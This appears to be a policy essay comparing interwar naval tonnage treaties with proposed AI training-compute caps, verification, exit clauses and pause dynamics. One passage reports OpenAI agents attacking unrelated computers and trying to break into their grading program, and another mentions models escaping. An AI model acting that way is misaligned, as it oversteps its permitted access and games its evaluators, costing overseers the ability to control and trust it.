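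If every ship had gained the full 3,000 tons, the 18 American capital ships would have grown by 54,000 tons in total and the 10 Japanese ships by 30,000. Both fleets would have been stronger and about a tenth heavier, but Japan would still have had about 57 per cent of the American tonnage.

The naval powers mainly wanted to fix their relative strength, so an improvement that every navy could make did little harm to their bargain. Such an improvement would do much more harm to a treaty meant to keep a technology below a dangerous level, because it would bring everyone closer to that level.

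Aircraft changed the value of a ton more than rebuilding did. The treaty limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers and the size and number of their guns, but not the number, range or bomb load of their aircraft. A carrier built in the 1920s still counted for the same tonnage in 1936, when it could carry much better aircraft.

The carrier limits followed the same 5:5:3 ratio as the battleship limits, so better aircraft need not have favoured any one navy. But by the end of 1936 Japan had used a much larger share of its carrier allowance than the United States had. Japan had about 68,000 tons of carriers, 84 per cent of the American total of 81,000. As carriers became more valuable, the balance moved towards Japan, although the treaty left the United States room to build more.

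### Hedley Bull's warning

Bull used this history to warn about nuclear weapons in a 1971 paper and a 1973 book on the SALT negotiations. He argued that limits on big-gun warships had encouraged work on alternatives, especially aircraft carriers and submarines, and that if the United States and the Soviet Union limited only their intercontinental nuclear weapons, they might similarly put more effort into other kinds. Ernest May summarises Bull's argument in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's volume.

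Gray thought the first SALT agreements, signed in 1972, were already having this effect. He admitted that the data were still missing, but pointed to a list of assurances in the Senate hearings on the agreements, one of which was to "maximize strategic capabilities within the constraints". This is good evidence that American officials planned to use whatever freedom the limits left them, but weaker evidence that the limits caused the new programmes, some of which the government might have wanted anyway.

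Bull's naval examples have the same weakness. Cruisers are good evidence for his warning because navies built them right up to the limits, but carriers are weaker evidence, since the treaty limited their tonnage too and aircraft would have improved without any naval treaty. His warning applies best to the money and designers that a limit frees for other work. A cap on AI training would also free money and people, many of whom already know how to make training cheaper.

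### Training compute as a measure

Developers train an AI model by using repeated arithmetic to adjust a huge number of internal values, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is more like the car's speed. Ten chips running for ten days can therefore do as much training as a hundred identical chips running for one day.

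Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute is a useful measure for regulators because models trained with more of it generally perform better, with "occasional surprising leaps". Developers cannot train a model without it, and officials can estimate the amount beforehand and verify it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, since only very expensive training runs reach it. Hughes's advisers chose capital ships in 1921 for similar reasons.

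Governments have mostly used compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. President Biden's order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also contains a threshold. That year, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill had a lower threshold, 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, for developers who modified a model it already covered.

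### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft of November 2025 uses thresholds mainly to ban training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it, so they limit compute as the best available proxy.

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
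| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The main cap is below the training compute developers had already used. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had probably passed the cap. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels. But Hughes's plan destroyed ships, whereas the draft lets people keep using old models because developers have already published many of them. In that respect, the draft is closer to the building holiday.

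The drafters also had to define what counts as an operation. Computers calculate faster but less exactly with shorter numbers. If two 8-bit operations counted as one 16-bit operation, a developer who performed 1.5 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations could claim to have done only 0.75 × 10²⁴ standard ones, which is under the cap. The draft prevents this by using either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The negotiators of 1922 had a similar problem with fuel, and they chose the definition that favored navies that sailed long distances.

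### How better methods erode a fixed cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year. They take this figure from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months.

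The table shows how this would affect a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The sixfold rate is slightly above Ho and colleagues' range, but their data end in 2023 and progress may have sped up since.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | Gain after five years | What the cap would admit after three years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 6 | 20 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
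| Threefold | 27 | 243 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 147 | 4,096 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Sixfold | 216 | 7,776 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

After three years at the threefold rate, a developer could obey the cap and still train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much compute, about nine times what DeepSeek used for V3. At the sixfold rate, the developer could train a model that would originally have needed more than twice the compute threshold in Biden's order.

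These estimates come from years when no treaty limited training, so a cap might change the rate. A cap would give developers more reason to use compute efficiently, as the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers did for naval architects with tonnage. But developers would also run fewer large experiments, which might slow the search for better methods, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

A steady yearly rate also hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Officials could plan for a steady decline, but they might learn of a jump only after someone had used it.

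The MIRI draft is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level, so it must account for gains that all sides share. The naval powers could ignore such gains when they rebuilt their battleships.

### Compute spent after training

Developers also spend compute on a model after its first training. They may train it further, which engineers call post-training, or give it more time to work through each problem when people use it. Using a finished model is called inference, and the compute it takes does not count as training. If a model writes 100,000 words of reasoning before it answers instead of 1,000, the answer takes roughly a hundred times as much compute.

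The draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its main cap. Similarly, navies could add 3,000 tons to an old battleship, about a tenth of a typical ship's tonnage. Because the cap on further training applies to each training run, a final treaty would have to explain how to add up several runs on the same model.

Inference is harder to limit than training. The draft would restrict research into better inference methods but let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that checking how people use an existing model is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought this difficulty was tolerable, because existing models did not seem capable enough to help much in building superintelligence.

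That judgement is now more than a year old. According to an opinion piece by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, Amodei argued in September 2026 that progress had sped up because AI now builds the next generation of AI. If Amodei is right, a cap on training leaves out much of the compute that drives progress. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control inference too.

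### Using a threshold only to trigger scrutiny

Pistillo and colleagues think a compute threshold should decide which models deserve a closer look, not whether a model is dangerous. They also think regulators need a way to update it. Compute does not track every risk and is an imprecise guide to how much harm a model could do. A small model trained for a dangerous purpose could do more harm than a much larger general one.

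Mistakes do less harm under this approach. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to pay for some tests, whereas a ban would prevent anyone from building the model. Neither approach catches a dangerous model that stays below the threshold.

Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because nobody knows how much compute would produce one. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether testing can happen early enough. Testing a model before release may be enough if the main danger is criminal misuse, because the developer can still keep the model private, but testing after training could be too late if the model itself might escape or attack other computers.

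One of the incidents before the September calls for a slower pace gives this worry some support. Sinha describes a group of OpenAI's agents attacking computers unrelated to their task and trying to break into the program that was grading them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an investigation of the incident in August. The incident shows that a model can do harm before its release, but not that a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is the right way to prevent that harm.

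### The problem of counting speed

Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and has offered SALT as a model. Sinha objects that SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, while nobody outside a company can measure how fast its AI is improving itself. He compares this with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

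The naval treaties did limit the pace of construction in one sense, because their replacement schedules set when each navy could start new battleships. This worked because laying a keel is a visible event with a date. AI research has no equivalent event. A treaty could try to measure the share of research that AI systems do, or how quickly new models improve on a fixed set of tests. But checking either number would require someone working inside the companies, and a company could prepare its models for tests it knew were coming.

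The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside the companies might be able to take such measurements. Sinha doubts their independence because the companies would invite them, contract them and keep some power to edit their findings. Government inspectors would be more independent, but they might learn more than a company or a rival country could accept. Sinha's objection is therefore strong against a speed limit that relies on outside observation but weaker against one with real inspection.

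### Chips and electricity as alternatives

Chips are physical objects, so in some ways they resemble ships more than training runs do. To enforce its compute cap, the MIRI draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to operate in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that the chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small, hidden cluster could therefore break the main cap only very slowly.

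The supply of chips is also easier to monitor than their use. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Small clusters are harder to find. By one estimate, intelligence agencies would probably find sites with 10,000 chips, might find sites with 1,000, and would have difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100.

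A limit on the total number of chips would cover both training and inference, so a developer could not avoid it by moving compute between them. But it would also restrict hospitals and businesses that only want to use existing models. The draft avoids this by monitoring chips and letting their owners keep using them for approved work.

The draft measures clusters in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that works twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. This corrects for faster hardware but not for more efficient training methods. If training efficiency triples each year, 16 H100s could do as much after three years as 432 could at the start.

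Electricity would be a worse unit, although foreign governments can estimate how much a large data centre uses. As chips and training methods improved, the same amount of electricity would achieve more. If chips became 1.4 times as efficient each year and training methods three times as efficient, a data centre could achieve about 74 times as much with the same electricity after three years. Power use also doesn't distinguish AI from other computing. It is useful for finding data centres but too crude for limiting them. The draft would also ban research into more efficient chips, partly because they would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

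### Whether a falling cap would help

A treaty could lower its cap every year to keep up with better methods, and the MIRI draft lets officials change its thresholds. At the threefold rate, the main cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years. It would reach 10²² FLOP, below which the draft requires no monitoring, after a little over four years, or after about two and a half years at the sixfold rate.

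The chip limit would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years at the threefold rate. Scher and colleagues recognise that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. They are not sure that anyone could monitor these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

A falling cap would therefore gain a few years, provided officials estimated the rate correctly and no sudden jump occurred. Each reduction would also stop more harmless projects or require more exceptions.

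Scher and colleagues propose slowing the drift itself by banning research into better general training methods. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a cap last. The naval powers limited ships but never tried to stop designers from improving them.

They would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention. The compute cap would then depend on a research ban that nobody could check by counting chips or operations.

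## How the treaties handled change and withdrawal, and what AI drafts do

The negotiators of 1922 expected ships and politics to change, so they wrote rules for revising and ending the Washington Treaty. An AI agreement would need similar rules that work faster, because better training methods could undo most of a compute cap's effect within a few years.

### Revision and exit in the naval treaties

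The Washington Treaty between the five powers ran until 31 December 1936, and none of them could leave before then in peacetime. After that date it would stay in force until two years after one of them gave notice, and that power did not have to give a reason. According to the text in Harding and Hughes, the notice would end the treaty for all five, and they would have to meet within a year.

The treaty was easier to end than to change. Any power that thought its security had changed could call a conference, but all the powers had to agree to an amendment. The United States also had to arrange a conference on new technology in August 1931, eight years after the treaty took effect. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, but it still could not rearm a ship it had promised to scrap or seize a warship it was building for another country.

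The fleet limits in the London Treaty of 1930 expired at the end of 1936 without any power having to give notice, and the signatories agreed to meet in 1935 to write a replacement. Under the treaty's "escalator clause", if a country outside the quotas, such as France or Italy, built ships that threatened one of the three members, that member could notify the other two and raise its own tonnage. According to the treaty text on NavWeaps, the other two could then increase theirs in proportion.

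Britain, France and the United States wrote more detailed safeguards into the 1936 treaty, whose text is also on NavWeaps. Each navy had to send the others a new ship's details at least four months before starting to build it. If a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship above the size limits, the members would consult for three months and could then exceed the limits too. The maximum gun calibre would rise from 14 inches to 16 if any Washington power had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937.

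The Washington Treaty also named ships to be scrapped. The official British text, published by the foreign ministry now called the FCDO (1924), lists 28 American, 20 British and 16 Japanese ships to scrap at the start. Each navy had six months to make them unfit for war and eighteen months to finish disposing of them. Naming the ships left little to argue about, and foreign observers could check whether a ship still existed.

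The London Treaty listed nine more capital ships for disposal but let each of the three navies keep one of them for training, after removing its side armour and some of its guns and boilers. A navy could restore a disabled ship, as Japan did with the *Hiei*, but not a destroyed one.

### Japan's two years of notice

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. *The Times*, quoted by British Official Wireless, called the event "universally foreseen". Press Association's *Japan to Act* reported that Saito, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, hoped for a new treaty before the old one ended. He said Japan would discard half its navy if Britain and the United States accepted a common maximum. Hull wrote in a telegram that he had acknowledged the notice, issued a press statement and planned no further reply.

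| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice |
| November 1935 | The British Cabinet approves seven new capital ships |
| March 1936 | Britain, France and the United States sign a new treaty without Japan |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington and London limits expire |
| 1 January 1937 | Britain begins two battleships, followed by three more by the end of July |
| October 1937 | The United States begins the *North Carolina* |
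| 4 November 1937 | Japan begins the *Yamato* |
| December 1941 | The *Yamato* enters service |

Britain made the best use of the notice period, approving its ships during it and starting two on the first day it could. The United States had passed the Vinson-Trammell Act before Japan gave notice, but it was in less of a hurry. Krepon points out that its building plans in 1936 did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942.

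Japan was considering new battleships long before it gave notice. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) describes designs that two leading naval architects prepared in 1928-29, when Japan expected to start replacing old ships in 1931. The designs stayed within 35,000 tons, and the London Treaty then postponed the replacements. Japan began building the *Yamato* ten months after the limits expired, going by the date in History Skills' *The Yamato battleship*.

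Japan's rivals learned from the notice when the limits would end but very little about what Japan would build. In February 1936 United Press Association's *Secret Building* relayed a London report that Japan was planning surprise construction for the day the treaty ended. British officials still expected Japan to keep to part of the new agreement, and the belief persisted that it could not afford a giant battleship.

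Japan called the *Yamato*'s 18.1-inch guns "special type 40 cm", which implied a 16-inch gun. According to a NavWeaps article, this name was still misleading American intelligence in October 1943. According to Military Wiki, the members of the 1936 treaty used its escalator clause in 1938 to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. They had to choose this limit without knowing what they needed to match.

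### The R Street Institute's argument

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has used Japan's exit to argue against limits on AI. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before a 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, supports talks and crisis channels but warns against signing anything binding. It argues that the other powers had reorganised their navies around the limits by the time Japan left, so the treaty favoured the country that was willing to defect. On this view, an AI treaty would also favour a defector, and cheating would be harder to detect.

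The point about planning is partly right. When the limits ended, Britain had committed itself to 14-inch guns and was short of factories for armour and heavy guns. Britain and the United States then kept to 35,000 tons until 1938, while Japan was building a much more powerful ship.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, but the limits bound it for two more years, and it started the *Yamato* after Britain had started five battleships and the United States one. R Street Institute's statement that Japan withdrew in 1934 "and began unrestricted construction" leaves out those two years. Japan's notice also freed the other powers. After 1936 they were limited by a new treaty, which they signed knowing Japan had refused to join and which let them respond to an outsider. Maurer's criticism that they tried to preserve the system for too long fits these facts better than the claim that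 the Washington Treaty trapped them.

Leaving the treaties also did not improve Japan's position in battleships, since the ratio between its fleet and the American one was still close to the treaty ratio in December 1941. The National Interest's *71,000 Tons of Total Terror* argues that Japan barely had the industry to build the first *Yamatos* and that Britain could outbuild Japan. Leaving did free Japan to build larger ships, but the first of them was not ready until the war had begun.

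The think tank blames the failure partly on the difficulty of verification, which is a poor explanation for an exit that Japan announced two years ahead. The explanation fits its other example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, much better, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. A secret training run would be more like that programme than like a battleship. However, the main AI drafts depend on inspectors, which the convention lacked.

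### Exit clauses in AI drafts

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines how a cap on training compute should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, while some weaker AI powers have not. He reviews eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, including the Washington Treaty and START, the 1991 Soviet-American nuclear arms treaty. None of them defines what its parties must achieve before they can safely end it. Most only set rules for a country that wants to leave early.

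Finke judges ending conditions by how well they track the real danger, how easily everyone can tell they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer by then. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could sabotage a condition based on the absence of AI accidents by causing an accident.

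He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A country could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

Finke would drop the early-exit option if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the Washington Treaty's "relative success". Japan did stay in the treaty for its full term, despite strong opposition in its navy. But the treaty was less durable than his account suggests. He places Japan's notice of withdrawal at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after the signing.

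A closely related version of MIRI's proposed treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version makes leaving much harder.

| Agreement | Length | Notice needed to leave | What a departing country must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | Two years, for any reason | Attend a conference |
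| Finke's proposal | Five years, with a possible two more | Four months, after extraordinary events | Nothing specified |
| Annotated MIRI draft | Unlimited | Twelve months, after extraordinary events | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

Japan left the naval system with its fleet and shipyards intact. Under the annotated draft, a departing country would lose the means to build advanced AI before it was free to do so. If it still tried, the remaining members could sabotage its computers or attack its data centres.

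These terms would remove most of the reward for leaving, but also most of the reason to give notice. A government that had decided to build advanced AI would do better to keep its chips and break the treaty, or to refuse to sign it. Finke similarly warns that countries are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The threat of attack would also be hard to believe if the departing country were the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons.

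The annotated draft would be easier to revise than the Washington Treaty was. Its members would review it every three years, and the head of its new agency could change the compute thresholds immediately if delay were dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of a fifteen-member council approved it. This would help officials respond quickly to a sudden improvement in training methods, but majority voting would let other countries outvote the United States or China on a limit that affected those two most. Scher and colleagues avoid this in their version by starting with a council of only those two countries.

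The notes to the annotated draft cite the naval list of ships as a precedent, but the draft does not name any AI models to destroy. A list of models would achieve little once people had copied them. The draft's nearest equivalent to the ship list is a rule requiring each country to find its large chip clusters and move them to declared sites within 120 days. The naval powers already knew which ships their rivals had when they wrote their list, but inspectors would have to find out whether a country had declared all its chips.

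### How much warning notice would give

Seven years passed between Japan's notice and the *Yamato*'s entry into service. Two of those years were the notice period, and about four were spent building the ship. Even without a notice clause, Japan's rivals would have had those four years, although they could not have learned everything about the ship.

AI would reverse these proportions. In the earlier example, a cluster of 100,000 chips completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. If a treaty let companies keep such clusters to serve customers, a country that gave two years' notice could prepare its data and software in the meantime, begin training the day its withdrawal took effect, and finish about 25 months after giving notice. With four months' notice, it would finish after about five months. In both cases, the notice period would provide nearly all the warning.

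A long notice period would not stop the technology from improving either. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same training run would achieve about 1.4 times as much four months after notice was given, and nine times as much after two years.

Finke chose a notice period of four months so that members could be free of the cap before a country outside the treaty overtook them. He imagines such a country acquiring enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve.

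A short notice period for leaving a treaty helps members respond to an outsider, but it gives them less protection from each other. The naval powers used separate rules for the two dangers. Leaving the Washington Treaty required two years' notice, but the escalator clause of 1930 had no waiting period and the 1936 clause required only three months. An AI treaty could do the same, with a long notice period for leaving and a faster right to respond to an outsider.

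An escalator clause would be riskier for AI, because if developers matched each other's increases in training compute, they would all get closer to the systems that the treaty was meant to prevent.

Notice also depends on a government's willingness to give it. Japan could not have built a battle fleet in secret, so it lost little by announcing its exit. A government that could hide a training run would give up an advantage by announcing its plans, so inspectors would have to provide the warning. If they found a secret run and another member then used Finke's exit clause, four months would be enough time for the cheating country to complete four 29-day runs.

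### Whether a pause stores up a surge

People who doubt the value of pausing AI often argue that researchers would keep finding better methods and factories would keep making chips during a pause, and that developers would use all of them at once when it ended. Finke accepts part of this. He expects AI to keep improving under a compute cap, and he thinks developers who expected the cap to expire would prepare for its end.

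The replacement schedules in the 1922 treaty, as printed in the FCDO text, set how many battleships each navy could have started each year if the London Treaty's battleship holiday had not postponed them.

| Navy | Starts allowed by the 1922 schedule, 1931-36 | Starts allowed in 1937 | Actual starts in 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| United States | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 6 | 1 | 1 |

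Britain clearly had a surge in 1937, and it had prepared for one by approving the ships in advance. The other two navies had been under the same ban but had no surge, so a pause was not enough to cause one by itself. Britain had the most old ships to replace, and it faced Germany and Italy as well as Japan. According to the history website Navy General Board, six powers were designing or building battleships by the mid-1930s, so the end of the limits coincided with a general return to rearmament.

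Britain's surge was also much too small to make up for the holiday. In November 1935 it planned to start seven capital ships from 1937 to 1939, two more than the old schedule allowed for those years. By the end of 1939 it would have started seven ships, compared with fifteen under the full schedule. The difference of eight overstates what the holiday prevented, since Britain would probably not have paid for all fifteen.

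Starting ships was also easier than finishing them, because armour and heavy guns were scarce. The holiday had increased the need for new battleships and reduced Britain's ability to build them.

Japan's shipyards kept more of their skill than American yards did because they had other warships to build. A 1951 U.S. Naval Institute article contrasts Japan's steady output of cruisers, destroyers, carriers and submarines with American yards that "slept" between the wars. The article exaggerates the American decline, but workers who had kept building large warships were probably better prepared to build the *Yamato*.

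AI developers under a training cap would be more like the Japanese yards than the British gun factories, because their engineers would still have work and their customers would still pay for chips. The battleship record is therefore weak evidence against a surge in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's stock of AI chips doubled each year and training methods became three times as efficient each year. After Finke's five years, developers could put about 7,800 times as much effective compute into training as at the start.

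Developers might have reached the same level without a pause, and probably sooner, because larger experiments would have helped them find better methods. The pause would make the last step more sudden, which could leave less time to notice problems in models of intermediate strength. A treaty could reduce the jump by limiting chip production and research, as the MIRI draft would, or by raising the cap in stages, as Finke suggests. If the cap started at 10²⁴ FLOP and rose tenfold each year, developers would need two years to reach 10²⁶.

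Raising the cap in stages would require governments to keep cooperating after the strictest limits had ended. The naval powers did not agree to raise their limits on total tonnage in stages, so those limits all ended on the same day.
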